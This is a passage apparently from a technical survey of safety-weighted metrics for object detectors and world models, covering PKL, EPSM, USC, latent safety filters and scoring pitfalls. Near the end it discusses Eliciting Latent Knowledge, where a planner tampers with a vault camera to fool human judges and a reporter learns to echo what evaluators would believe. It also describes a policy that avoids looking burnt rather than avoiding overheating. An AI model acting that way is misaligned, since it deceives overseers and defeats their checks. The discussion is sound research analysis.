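With an assumed reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the dashcam car must brake at 6.1 metres per second squared to avoid the pedestrian. If the detector misses the pedestrian for another 0.2 seconds, the required braking rises to 7.4, more than the car's maximum of 7. Because the method ignores lanes, it calculates a required braking of 2.1 for the parked car, although the driver needn't brake for it at all.

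On two driving datasets, 65% to 93% of detection errors fell below the criticality thresholds that Kaul and colleagues chose. They recommend using their measures to find errors worth investigating, not to replace closed-loop tests.

### Covering the near side

A third approach looks at the shape of the error. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *USC*, argue that a predicted box should cover the whole object as seen from the car and should never be farther away than the object. Their score for a matched pair of boxes, uncompromising spatial constraints (USC), is the product of two parts:

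$$\mathrm{USC}=\frac{\mathrm{Area}(P\cap G)}{\mathrm{Area}(G)}\times\left(\prod_{i\in\{c,l,r\}}\frac{d_i^G}{\max(d_i^P,d_i^G)}\right)^{1/3}$$

The first part is the share of the real object $G$ that the predicted box $P$ covers in the camera's view. The second compares the distances $d$ from the car to each box's closest, leftmost and rightmost points.

If the detector places a pedestrian straight ahead at 21 metres instead of 20, the box covers about 91% of the pedestrian and the distance ratio is 0.95, so USC is about 0.86. If it places the pedestrian at 19 metres, USC is 1. Overestimating the distance by one metre lowers USC more at close range, to 0.58 when the detector places the pedestrian at 6 metres instead of 5.

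*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) revisits the metric, but its printed distance formula gives a perfect score of 1 to any box that is too far away. The earlier paper's formula matches the description in both papers.

USC applies only to objects that the detector has found. To account for the rest, Liao and colleagues average it over all matched objects in each class, then over classes, to get mAUSC, and combine that with NDS:

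$$\text{USC-NDS}=\tfrac12\,[\mathrm{NDS}+\mathrm{mAUSC}]$$

A missed pedestrian therefore lowers USC-NDS no more than a missed parked car would, and only half as much as it lowers NDS. The table shows the example under each score, assuming a collision with the parked car would have an EPSM severity of 0.2.

| Score | Missed parked car | Missed pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Change in NDS | −0.000005 | −0.000005 |
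| PKL at one moment (lower is better) | 0.0003 | 1.15 |
| Volk and colleagues' factor | 1 | 0.5 or 0 |
| EPSM object score, other object detected | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Required braking, m/s² | 2.1 | 6.1 |
| Change in USC-NDS | −0.0000025 | −0.0000025 |

The 2026 paper also uses a measure of overlap from the team's earlier work that gives more weight to the near side. Adding roadside sensors to a car's lidar raised ordinary AP from 57.0% to 67.5%, but when Liao and colleagues matched boxes by the weighted overlap, AP rose only from 55.1% to 55.8%. The roadside data helped the car find objects, but their predicted positions tended to be slightly too far away, an error that ordinary scores can hide.

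### Two tests against collisions

A safety-weighted score can fail to predict crashes even if it seems sensible. Researchers can test a score by putting several detectors into the same simulated car and checking whether those with better scores crash less.

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested 16 lidar detectors, which they produced by training eight designs and saving each one halfway through training and at the end. Each detector sent its bounding boxes to PlanT, a learned planner, which drove 36 city routes of about 1.5 kilometres in the CARLA simulator.

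In 2022, Liao and colleagues tested 12 camera-based detectors: two existing ones and ten fine-tuned versions of one of them. A simulated car drove to a parking space while a pedestrian crossed its path, and the car braked fully whenever the detector reported an object within braking distance. They ran the simulation 100 times per detector, varying the pedestrian, the timing and the light. The 2026 paper repeats these results as its evidence for USC and adds no new closed-loop test.

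The table shows the absolute value of each score's correlation with collisions. The intervals use the same approximation as for NAVSIM and treat the detectors as independent.

| Study | Score | Correlation with collisions | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schreier and colleagues | AP weighted by closeness | 0.955 | 0.87 to 0.98 |
| Schreier and colleagues | NDS | 0.907 | 0.75 to 0.97 |
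| Schreier and colleagues | AP | 0.903 | 0.74 to 0.97 |
| Schreier and colleagues | Change in plan (ADE) | 0.770 | 0.44 to 0.92 |
| Liao and colleagues | USC-NDS | 0.925 | 0.75 to 0.98 |
| Liao and colleagues | mAUSC | 0.814 | 0.45 to 0.95 |
| Liao and colleagues | NDS | 0.806 | 0.43 to 0.94 |
| Liao and colleagues | mAP | 0.699 | 0.21 to 0.91 |

Ordinary scores did well in both studies. In each, the best predictor gave extra weight to nearby objects or their near sides, but the intervals overlap so much that the ranking could easily change with other detectors.

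Schreier and colleagues also used CARLA's driving score, which combines progress with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. NDS had a correlation of 0.85 with this score, compared with 0.81 for ordinary AP and 0.78 for the change in plan. Weighting AP by closeness made it a better predictor of collisions but a worse predictor of the driving score. They suggest that this weighting favours defensive cars that complete less of the route. They count total collisions, so a car that stops early can have fewer because it drives less.

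### Why the two studies favour different scores

The studies don't contradict each other, because Schreier and colleagues did not test USC, and Liao and colleagues, who proposed it, did not test a planner-based score. Schreier and colleagues did not test PKL either. Their planner-based scores measure the distance in metres between the path planned from true objects and the path planned from detected ones.

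That distance has the same weakness as any displacement error. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, for example, displacement from a human driver's path had no clear relationship with closed-loop driving performance. The same planner produced the scores and drove the car, so a mismatch between planners can't explain the result. PKL might do better because it uses probabilities, or worse because its planner would usually differ from the car's own.

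The choice of detectors probably favoured USC. Liao and colleagues fine-tuned five of their 12 detectors with a loss that rewards boxes for containing the whole object, which is close to what USC measures. Compared with five versions fine-tuned in the ordinary way, this raised mAUSC from 75.7% to 78.5% but NDS only from 50.7% to 50.9%. NDS varied so little among the fine-tuned detectors that it could hardly predict which ones would crash. Ten of the 12 detectors also came from the same network, so the intervals understate the true uncertainty.

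Schreier and colleagues' detectors differed in design and amount of training. Such differences tend to make a detector better or worse at everything, so almost any sensible score will correlate with driving performance, as image error did when Babaeizadeh and colleagues compared different sizes of one model. Schreier and colleagues also calculated the detection scores on the same drives in which they counted collisions. A score from a public dataset, with different streets and traffic, would probably predict collisions less well.

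The braking rule in the parking test also matters, because falsely detecting a pedestrian makes the car stop. This can only reduce collisions, and the test did not count needless stops. A detector that reported obstacles everywhere would therefore cause no collisions in this test, even though the car could never park. USC is similarly lenient towards boxes that are too large or too near.

Collision counts can also include crashes that no detector could have prevented. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) ran a simulated braking system on 155 routes, three times each, and found that braking could not have prevented most of the collisions. It counts a collision as preventable only if the car was not hit from the side or behind and the need to brake arose early enough, which at 50 km/h means at least 2.7 seconds before contact. Counting only preventable collisions would test detection scores more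 fairly than counting all collisions.

Liao and colleagues (2026) added the near-side overlap to the training loss of SparseDrive, a network that detects objects and plans a path. The collision rate fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, averaged over ten training runs, but NDS also fell, from 52.4% to 51.5%. A team choosing by NDS would have picked the version with more collisions. However, these are open-loop collisions on nuScenes, where the human driver never crashed, and the difference is about two plans in 6,000.

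### How PKL ranks the best detectors

Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020), in *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, calculated PKL for every detector submitted to the nuScenes challenge. PKL and mAP ranked all the detectors in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Among the competitive detectors (mAP above 0.45), the correlation was only 0.47. The choice of score therefore matters most to a team choosing among the best detectors. No test against crashes shows which ranking is right.

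Their results also suggest caution with PKL. For a detector called MEGVII, mAP fell from 0.53 overall to 0.37 at night, but PKL improved from 0.77 to 0.30. Guo and colleagues think planning may be easier at night because there are fewer objects, particularly pedestrians. PKL can therefore improve because the recordings are easier for the planner, even if the detector performs worse.

PKL also depends on the confidence threshold, since the planner needs a definite list of objects. Changing MEGVII's threshold for cars moved its PKL between 0.77 and 2.61, while MEGVII differed by only 0.12 from the better of the two rivals that Guo and colleagues examined closely. They mostly report the median over frames to limit the effect of outliers. This is a poor choice for safety, because a detector could miss a pedestrian in 1% of frames without changing the median.

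Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024), in *Object criticality for safer navigation*, point out that PKL measures distance from the ideal plan, and that even a small difference can be unsafe. They tried keeping every detection that would be dangerous if real, even when the detector had little confidence in it. In one scene, this restored a bus that the detector would otherwise have discarded, and the planned path improved. Over ten sequences, however, the median PKL worsened from 22.7 to 27.3 because the extra false detections changed many plans unnecessarily. Choosing the setting with the lower median PKL would therefore have meant discarding the bus again.

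### From a correlation to a crash forecast

Even a strong correlation across detectors doesn't reveal how many crashes a better score would prevent. Liao and colleagues attempt such a forecast in their 2026 paper, for a junction where a mix of human-driven and automated cars would have 5.48 collisions a year. They assume a correlation of −0.8 between AP with the near-side overlap and collisions, guided by the parking test, and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points in AP. Each extra point then prevents

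$$0.8\times\frac{\sqrt{5.48}}{5}\approx 0.37$$

collisions a year. Roadside sensors improve AP by 7.5 points in their comparison, so the forecast falls to 2.67 collisions.

The estimate is flawed because the square root describes how much a yearly count with an average of 5.48 varies by chance, whereas the formula needs the variation between cars with different detectors. The same calculation gives a negative number of collisions after a 15-point improvement. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate relies on strong assumptions and call for closed-loop simulations and long-term field studies.

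## What if the dangerous quantity cannot be seen in the image?

If the dangerous quantity isn't visible in the image, a model with no pixel-level error can still miss the danger. When a safe state and a harmful one produce the same frame, a single prediction matches both perfectly. For example, a pan of wax can look the same whether or not it is about to overheat.

### Hot wax and an opaque bottle

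Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, studied this problem on a robot arm. The arm had a latent safety filter, a program that uses a world model to check each proposed action and replaces any that seem too dangerous.

The filter needs a classifier $\ell(z)$, which gives a positive number if the latent state $z$ is safe and a negative one if it is unsafe. A second network estimates the value of taking action $a$:

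$$Q(z,a) = \min\big\{\ell(z),\ \max_{a'} Q(z',a')\big\}$$

Here $z'$ is the predicted next latent state. The minimum makes the value depend on the worst moment ahead instead of on a total. If the safest available sequence of actions leads through classifier values of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4, the value is 0.2. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) explain in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* that a negative value means the robot will fail whatever it does. The filter accepts an action whose value is above a threshold. Otherwise, a fallback policy picks the action with the highest value.

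In the wax task, the arm held a pan of wax on a hot plate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. Kim and colleagues trained Dreamer world models on 180 recordings of a person lifting the pan by remote control. One model received ordinary camera images, and another also received infrared images, which show temperature. In 20 trials each, the filter with infrared always lifted the pan in time, while the camera-only filter failed to lift it in 17.

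The camera-only filter tended to override the original policy before the wax overheated, but its fallback policy usually left the pan where it was. In one recording of a lift, the camera-only model wrongly predicted that the wax would overheat anyway. If the model predicts that lifting the pan is as dangerous as leaving it, the fallback policy has no basis for choosing to lift it. An overly pessimistic prediction can therefore lead to an unsafe action.

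In the rice task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. More than five spilled grains counted as a failure. One world model used only the camera, and another also used a touch sensor on the gripper. Both had trained on 650 recordings, half of them with an empty bottle. The robot then tilted a full bottle 50 times. For each spill, Kim and colleagues checked how risky each model had rated the "action chunk" (a short planned sequence of movements) that caused it. The camera-only model had put the risk of a spill below 20% for more than half of these chunks, while the model with touch had done so for only one.

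Kim and colleagues distinguish an estimation gap from a prediction gap. The wax task has an estimation gap because the camera doesn't show whether the wax is currently too hot. In the rice task, the camera shows a spill once it happens but gives too little warning, which is a prediction gap.

Missing information may not explain the whole prediction gap. Since half of the training bottles were empty, a model given only the information that a steep tilt was coming should predict a spill risk near 50%. The correct estimate would be lower if the bottle had already been tilted for a while without spilling, but Kim and colleagues describe the camera-only predictions as miscalibrated.

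### Avoiding the sight of failure

Kim and colleagues also built a simulation in which a small vehicle starts on a hot disc and must leave before it overheats. The ordinary image shows burn damage only after the vehicle has left the disc. The policy trained with infrared images accelerated off the disc. The camera-only policy stopped and stayed there, so the vehicle overheated but never looked burnt.

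The camera-only policy had learned to avoid the evidence of failure rather than the failure. A score based on predicted images would also miss the failure, because the stationary vehicle looks undamaged in every frame.

### Measuring what an image reveals

A team can check for an estimation gap before building a controller. Let $Y$ be the label "safe" or "unsafe" and $X$ the image. The mutual information between them is

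$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X)$$

where the entropy $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the image, and $H(Y\mid X)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterward. The remaining uncertainty is hard to calculate for images, but any classifier gives a limit on it, because its average log loss can't be lower than $H(Y\mid X)$. So

$$I(Y;X) \ge H(Y) - \text{average log loss}$$

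Kim and colleagues calculate this lower bound, known as the Barber–Agakov bound, as follows:

1. Run recorded images through the world model's encoder.
2. Train a linear probe to predict the safety label from the encoder's output.
3. Rescale the probe's confidence on separate data, a step called temperature scaling, because overconfident predictions inflate the log loss.
4. Measure the log loss on further unseen data and subtract it from $H(Y)$.
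5. Divide by $H(Y)$, so that 1 means the image settles the question and 0 means the probe found nothing useful.

| Task and input | Share of possible information | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, camera | 0.221 | 87.0% | 62.6% |
| Wax, infrared | 0.801 | 96.9% | 98.3% |
| Wax, both | 0.853 | 97.9% | 98.8% |
| Rice, camera | 0.962 | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| Rice, touch | 0.221 | 83.8% | 68.7% |
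| Rice, both | 0.968 | 99.5% | 98.8% |

An accuracy of 87% is less impressive than it sounds because most wax images are safe. If 15% were unsafe, answering "safe" every time would score 85%, and the camera probe's two accuracy figures would mean that it caught only about 28% of the unsafe images. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe images, already makes this problem visible because chance is 50%. A team that reports it may learn little more from the mutual information.

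The bound has limits. A low value doesn't prove that the image lacks the information, because the probe may be too simple or the encoder may have dropped something visible, as happened to the Pong ball. Only four of the wax test's 40 recordings were left for the final measurement. Someone also has to label the images, which required an infrared camera in the wax task.

In the rice results, the camera scores 0.962 because it shows spills after they happen, so this measurement can't detect a prediction gap. To test prediction, Kim and colleagues gave each world model three frames, ran it forward for 16 steps, and compared the predicted outcome with the real one. The camera-only model was right 98.2% of the time and the model with touch 98.5%. The difference was clear only when their predictions differed. The model with touch was right in 75% of those cases, and in 39% of them the camera-only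 model predicted a safe outcome but the rice spilled.

### Two remedies and their cost in caution

For the wax, Kim and colleagues used infrared images only during training. The new world model received ordinary images but learned to reconstruct both ordinary and infrared ones. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials without using an infrared camera.

This training didn't add information to the camera image, and the new encoder captured only 0.15 of the possible information. Kim and colleagues think the model learned how actions affect the danger, especially that lifting the pan makes overheating less likely. It still couldn't tell when to lift the pan. If infrared brightness rises linearly with temperature, as their threshold suggests, this filter intervened at about 67°C on average (standard deviation 4°C). The filter with an infrared camera intervened at about 71°C (standard deviation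 1.5°C).

Lifting early is harmless in this test, and a rule that lifted the pan immediately would also have succeeded 20 times out of 20. In a real kitchen, lifting early might leave food undercooked.

For the rice, they left the world model unchanged and adjusted the threshold at which the filter stops the robot. They used conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from past errors. For each of the 50 recorded spills, they took the highest risk the model had predicted for the chunk that caused it. They set the threshold at the sixth-lowest of these values, to let through about 12% of spills. That rate is guaranteed only if new trials resemble the recorded ones. The resulting threshold was a predicted risk of 2% for the camera-only model and 24% for the model with touch.

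| Filter | Full bottles poured | Empty bottles poured |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

Each figure comes from 50 trials. Both filters reached about the intended level of safety, but the camera-only filter did so by rarely letting the robot pour, and it treated full and empty bottles almost alike.

Teaching the filter to avoid unfamiliar situations probably wouldn't solve this, because a closed bottle looks familiar whether or not it contains rice. Seo and colleagues detect unfamiliar situations by training several predictors and treating strong disagreement between them as a danger. They exclude uncertainty that comes from chance or from quantities the sensors don't show, because counting it could make the filter too cautious.

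### How many safe actions must a filter refuse?

A filter has to treat two situations alike if they produce the same latent state. If only one is dangerous, the filter can't prevent the harm without refusing the safe one too. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian measured this problem in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (November 2026). They sort recorded actions into cells with similar latent states and actions. Their measure, the overlap, is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one.

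Suppose one cell contains 40 safe actions and no unsafe ones, a second contains 50 safe and 1 unsafe, and a third contains 10 safe and 9 unsafe. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no unsafe action must refuse the last two cells, which contain 60 of the 100 safe actions. The overlap is therefore 60%. Mootz and colleagues prove that the overlap is always the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter can refuse.

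One experiment compared three filters in a simulated maze, where a planner steered a ball to a goal past a block in a random position. The first filter used the planner's own latent state, from a world model trained without safety labels. The second used a world model trained on prediction and safety labels together. The third used a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. Every filter was calibrated to accept about 2% of unsafe actions.

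| Latent state used by the filter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions accepted when the block was the danger | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's own | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| Trained jointly | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of goals, but the ball hit a wall in 37% of runs and the block in 11%. The separate encoder cut these figures to 6% and 1%.

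The refusal rates are far below the overlap because the tested filters could make different decisions within a cell and were allowed to miss some unsafe actions. The overlap also depends on how finely the data are divided. For the separate encoder, it fell from about 53% to 37% as the number of latent-state groups rose from 50 to 200. The overlap is therefore more useful for comparing latent states at the same resolution than for predicting how often a particular filter will refuse.

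The filter on the planner's latent state met the 2% limit overall, but it accepted 15% of the unsafe actions in which the block was the danger. Most of the other dangers came from walls, and the ball's position and speed were enough to predict those dangers.

The block was visible in the images, but the planner's encoder had dropped it. Mootz and colleagues point out that a second encoder can recover only what is in the observation, so no encoder for ordinary images could fully close the gap in the wax task. Their results come from one simulated maze. They calibrated the filters on random actions, so the 2% guarantee doesn't strictly cover the actions a planner chooses.

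### What happens while the camera looks away

A quantity can also be hidden for only part of a video. Suppose a child walks behind a parked van. While the van blocks the view, the dashcam model can predict every pixel correctly whether it represents the child as walking on, standing still or gone. The difference affects the pixel error only when the child steps out on the other side.

In *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether events in generated videos continue while the camera is turned away. In one example, a cat is about to jump onto a bed when the camera turns away, and when the camera turns back, the cat should be on the bed. They generated 9,600 videos with 23 models. Only 2,073 showed the object leaving the view and returning clearly enough to judge, partly because some models kept it on screen despite instructions to turn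 the camera.

Objects that disappeared and returned tended to be in the same state as when they disappeared, as if the event had paused. A vision-language model scored each returning object's state from 0 to 1 by answering yes-or-no questions. Gen3C builds a 3D record of where surfaces were in the scene, which can't supply changes that happened afterward. It brought the object back in 73% of its videos, more than any other model, but scored only 0.640 for the object's state.

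Changes in place, such as folding or tipping over, were harder than movements to a new position. Adding a change in place to an event lowered the average score for the returning object's state by 0.068, while adding a movement raised it by 0.038. Lu and colleagues suggest that a new position gives the model something to track against the background.

Objects' correctness while in view only moderately predicted their correctness on return, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.79 across models. When the video model Wan-Fun 2.1 grew from 1.3 billion to 14 billion parameters, its score for the returning object's state fell from 0.657 to 0.621. That drop is small and probably rests on fewer than 100 judgeable videos per model. Human judges preferred the video that the automatic score ranked lower in only 8 of 136 comparisons of returning objects' states, which supports the scoring method.

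These scenes show everyday events involving people and animals, not traffic accidents. The prompt also described the event, so the models had enough information to get the answer right, unlike in the wax task.

### The tampered camera

The limiting case is a model that perfectly predicts what a camera will show, even after someone has tampered with the camera. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this case in a thought experiment about a vault that holds a diamond. A learned model predicts the video that the vault's camera will record after each possible sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and a planner picks a sequence whose video looks good to them.

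Some plans stop the thief, while others let the thief take the diamond but leave a fake in its place or make the camera show an old picture. The predicted video looks equally good in each case and matches the later recording exactly. Earlier examples of planners choosing dangerous plans relied on a mistake in the model. Here the model has no such mistake, so further training on camera images won't help.

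Christiano and colleagues argue that the missing fact must still be somewhere inside the model, because without some internal trace of the tampering, the model couldn't have predicted what the camera would show afterward. They propose training an extra network, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" from the model's internal state. The training would use simple cases where people are sure of the answer.

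But two reporters would do equally well in this training. One translates the model's internal state into an answer. The other works out what a person would conclude from the video, so it answers "yes" whenever a fake is good enough to fool people. Since both give the same answers in every simple case, developers can't tell from the training error which one they have.

In June 2026, Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved a general version of this result in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Suppose the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation. A training method that depends only on behaviour can't choose between systems that behave equally well in training, so it may produce one that gives the answers the evaluator would approve, even where the evaluator is wrong. The proof doesn't show that this is likely. It also doesn't rule out methods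 that examine a model's internal workings, which Friedl and colleagues suggest for future research.

One response is to add sensors, as Kim and colleagues did with infrared and touch. Christiano and colleagues think independent sensors are sensible but don't want to rely on them, because a sophisticated enough plan might fool all of them at once. They also consider it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself. In *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center argues that no possible sensor would reveal some kinds of tampering, such as an army of tiny machines replacing everything in the room with convincing fakes.

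The reply is convincing for a pan or a bottle, because the robot has no practical way to make a thermometer give a false reading. It gets weaker as planners get better at finding plans that affect the sensors. The simulated vehicle on the hot disc could keep its camera image clean with a simple plan, staying where it was, and one infrared camera was enough to correct it.

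## How should a safety-weighted metric be chosen?

A team choosing a safety-weighted metric should start from the harm it wants to prevent and work back to what it measures. PKL, EPSM and USC come with most of the choices already made, so a team that adopts one of them should check that it agrees with those choices. There are five steps:

1. State the harm as a harm function.
2. List the variables that decide it.
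3. Choose where to measure: in the predicted pixels, in physical quantities recovered from them, or in a predicted outcome such as "safe" or "unsafe".
4. Set the weights of different errors from their costs.
5. Choose how to combine many cases into one score.

For example, the dashcam car might be approaching a pedestrian crossing at 50 km/h. Its world model predicts whether someone at the kerb will step out, and the car brakes or holds its speed based on that prediction.

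### Harm and the variables behind it

Suppose harm is the impact speed in km/h, plus 1 each time the car brakes hard, because a van might run into the back of it. One collision at 50 km/h is then as bad as 50 hard stops. That ratio is a value judgment, and writing it down lets other people dispute it.

Changing one variable at a time and recalculating the harm shows which variables matter. On a dry road, the car stops for a pedestrian 15 metres ahead. On a wet road, where it brakes at only 4 metres per second squared, it hits the same pedestrian at 31 km/h, so road grip matters. Changing the colour of the pedestrian's coat doesn't change the harm, so the metric can ignore it. The variables that matter at the crossing are whether and when anyone enters the car's lane, how far ahead they are, how fast the car is going and how well it can brake.

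### Weighted pixels or physical state?

Weighting the pixels that show pedestrians is the smallest change to an ordinary score, but it doesn't fix the double penalty. If every squared error in the distant pedestrian's 160 pixels is multiplied by $w$, a model that paints road over the pedestrian has a total squared error of $160w \times 0.4^2$. A model that draws the pedestrian eight pixels too far left has an error of $160(w+1) \times 0.4^2$, because the pixels under the misplaced figure are also wrong. The model that erased the pedestrian scores better however large $w$ is. Weighted pixels also don't distinguish a pedestrian drawn too near from one drawn too far away. They are more useful as a training loss, as in the Pong experiments.

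A state-based metric instead recovers physical quantities from the predicted image and compares those. *Zero-shot Safety Prediction for Autonomous Robots with Foundation World Models* (Mao, Dai and colleagues, 2024) proposes one such metric, the centroid distance. A segmentation model outlines each object in the real and predicted images, and the metric is the distance between the centres of an object's two outlines.

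They tested several models on a simulated lunar lander, which counted as safe when its horizontal position was between 8 and 12 on a scale from 0 to 20. One was a conventional world model. The others extracted object positions with a segmentation model and predicted the next positions with either a small trained network (MLP or LSTM) or a general language model (GPT-3.5 or Gemma). The table shows results for predicting ten steps ahead from four past frames. The F1 score combines precision and recall, treating "safe" as the positive class, and a perfect score is 1.

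| Model | MSE | SSIM | Horizontal position error | F1 | Unsafe sequences called safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional world model | 0.1925 | 0.693 | 3.61 | 0.85 | 100% |
| Segmentation + MLP | 0.0008 | 0.994 | 0.07 | 0 | 55% |
| Segmentation + LSTM | 0.0011 | 0.993 | 0.14 | 0 | 8% |
| Segmentation + GPT-3.5 | 0.0006 | 0.995 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0% |
| Segmentation + Gemma | 0.0016 | 0.992 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 13% |

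Among the four segmentation models, SSIM was almost constant while F1 ranged from 0 to 0.98. Position error was no better a guide, since the model with the smallest error had an F1 of 0. Mao and colleagues think the trained networks predicted paths that were too smooth and left out brief departures from the safe zone. This would explain missed violations, but not an F1 of exactly 0, which means a model never correctly called a safe sequence safe. The two F1 scores of 0 may therefore reflect a mistake in the experiment.

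F1 can be high even when a model misses every violation. The conventional model called every sequence safe, but it still scored 0.85 because about three-quarters of the sequences were safe.

At the crossing, a state-based metric should therefore use the smallest gap between car and pedestrian at any point in the prediction, rather than the average or final position. If the pedestrian is missing from the prediction, there is no position to compare, and the safest rule is to score the error as the full harm of not braking.

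Recovering the state from an image adds its own errors. *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models* (Peper, Mao and Ruchkin, 2025) argues for building models whose latent states correspond directly to physical quantities, which would make this step unnecessary.

### Predicting the outcome

The third option is to measure only whether the model predicts the right outcome. *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin, 2024) compares two ways of predicting safety from camera images. A direct predictor takes recent images and labels a future time step "safe" or "unsafe". A forecast-then-judge predictor uses a world model to predict the future image, then passes it to an evaluator, a separate program that decides whether the image shows a safe situation. A metric based on outcomes in predicted images needs the same kind of evaluator.

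*How Safe Am I Given What I See?* compares a direct predictor with a forecast-then-judge predictor on two simulated tasks, keeping a racing car on its track and keeping a pole within 6 degrees of vertical. The researchers expected the forecast-then-judge predictor to do better over long horizons because it learns how the system moves, but it got worse faster than the direct predictor. The paper lists this among its "counterintuitive results". In the full version (2023), the direct predictor's F1 for the racing car was 97% at 20 steps and 81% at 100 steps, compared with 93% and 53% for the forecast-then-judge predictor. Surprisingly, direct predictors trained on one controller also did no better than those trained on a mixture of controllers.

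Forecasting whole images, without first compressing them into a latent state, worked worst. With one evaluator, this method had an F1 below 7% at every horizon. It labeled at most 3% of unsafe cases safe, but only because it labeled nearly everything unsafe.

Mao and colleagues also tried to preserve safety information in the latent state by adding a safety term to the training loss, with a weight of 4,096 (the number of pixels in the image). This did not help, as the evaluator was correct on 96.7% of reconstructed racing-car images with the term and 96.8% without it.

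*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) partly reversed the result on long horizons by using newer world models. Its best forecast-then-judge predictor beat every direct predictor on the racing car. At 60 steps, its F1 was 94.6%, compared with 88.0% for the best direct predictor. The gain came from one design, which compresses images into discrete codes and forecasts them with a transformer. Forecast-then-judge still lost when it used the older LSTM forecaster. On small physical racing cars, the best predictors of each kind performed about equally. Even the winning predictor misclassified 36% of unsafe racing-car cases as safe at 180 steps.

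The 2025 study also found that an evaluator can be much less accurate on forecast images than on real ones. On real racing-car images, the evaluator had an F1 of 99.6% and labelled 0.4% of unsafe images safe. On 500 distorted images from the forecaster, its F1 fell to 63.9% and it labelled 53% of unsafe images safe. Mao and colleagues reduced this 53% to 7% by adjusting the evaluator for each image until it gave confident, consistent answers across altered copies. So a team can't rely on an evaluator, or a pedestrian detector, that it has tested only on real images.

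For the crossing, the best choice is probably to recover the physical state and calculate the outcome from it. A "safe" or "unsafe" label doesn't distinguish a pedestrian who steps back with a centimetre to spare from one who never moved. Recording the state also lets the team change the harm function later without relabelling anything. A learned evaluator makes more sense when nobody can write down the rule.

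### Weighing misses against false alarms

If someone steps out, the right action is to brake, with a harm of 1. Holding speed has a harm of 50, so a miss costs 49 more than the right action. If nobody steps out, braking costs 1 more than holding speed. When the probability of someone stepping out is $p$, the car should brake if

$$49p > 1-p, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{1}{1+49} = 0.02$$

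If a system should intervene when the risk exceeds 2%, estimating a 30% risk as 3% still leads to the right action, but estimating a 3% risk as 1% leads to the wrong one, even though the error is much smaller.

The same weights can change which of the 2024 racing-car predictors is better. The table uses their average results at 100 steps. Half of the test cases were safe, so the share of false alarms can be calculated from the other two figures.

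| | Direct | Forecast-then-judge |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 81% | 53% |
| Unsafe cases called safe (misses) | 30% | 23% |
| Safe cases called unsafe (false alarms) | 11% | 56% |
| Cost per 1,000 cases, 50% unsafe | 7,505 | 5,865 |
| Cost per 1,000 cases, 10% unsafe | 1,592 | 1,620 |
| Cost per 1,000 cases, 0.1% unsafe | 129 | 569 |

The direct predictor has a clearly higher F1 score. If a missed unsafe case counts 49 times as much as a false alarm, the other predictor does better on the balanced test set, but it does slightly worse if 10% of cases are unsafe and much worse if only 0.1% are. A team therefore needs to know how common unsafe cases are where the car will drive, as well as how much each kind of error matters. These figures are only an illustration, because results varied widely between controllers and neither predictor's decision threshold was set for this weighting.

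### The forecaster's dilemma

Crashes matter most, but scoring a model only on the approaches that ended in one rewards it for overpredicting crashes. Suppose that someone steps out in 10% of approaches and that, without braking, the car would hit them. A calibrated model, one whose probabilities match how often things happen, predicts a crash with probability 0.1 each time. A second model always predicts a crash. Scored only on the crashes, the second model has a squared error of 0 and the calibrated one has $(1-0.1)^2 = 0.81$. Over all approaches, the second model's average squared error is 0.90 and the calibrated model's is 0.09.

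Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* and showed that it also affects forecasts of quantities. In a simulation, they compared the best possible forecast with an "extremist" forecast that was always 2.5 standard deviations higher. The extremist forecast's mean squared error was about ten times as large across all outcomes (6.96 against 0.67), but smaller on the highest 5% of outcomes (1.61 against 2.12).

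Keeping every case but giving crashes more weight doesn't solve the problem. If an error on a crash counts $w$ times as much, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is

$$\frac{wp}{wp+1-p}$$

instead of the true probability $p$. With $w = 49$ and $p = 0.1$, the best-scoring forecast is 84%. A score is called proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities, and weighting by outcome makes a proper score improper.

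The dilemma is worst when events are hard to predict, as a crash usually is two seconds ahead. This is one reason to pair accident clips with routine clips, as the Wisconsin team did, especially at longer horizons.

Grouping cases by forecast avoids the bias. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) recommends collecting cases with a similar forecast and checking what happened. If the model gives a 10% risk on each of 500 approaches, someone should step out on about 50. But passing this check isn't enough, because a model that always gives the overall average risk is also calibrated, even though it never distinguishes a dangerous approach from a safe one.

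### Threshold-weighted scores

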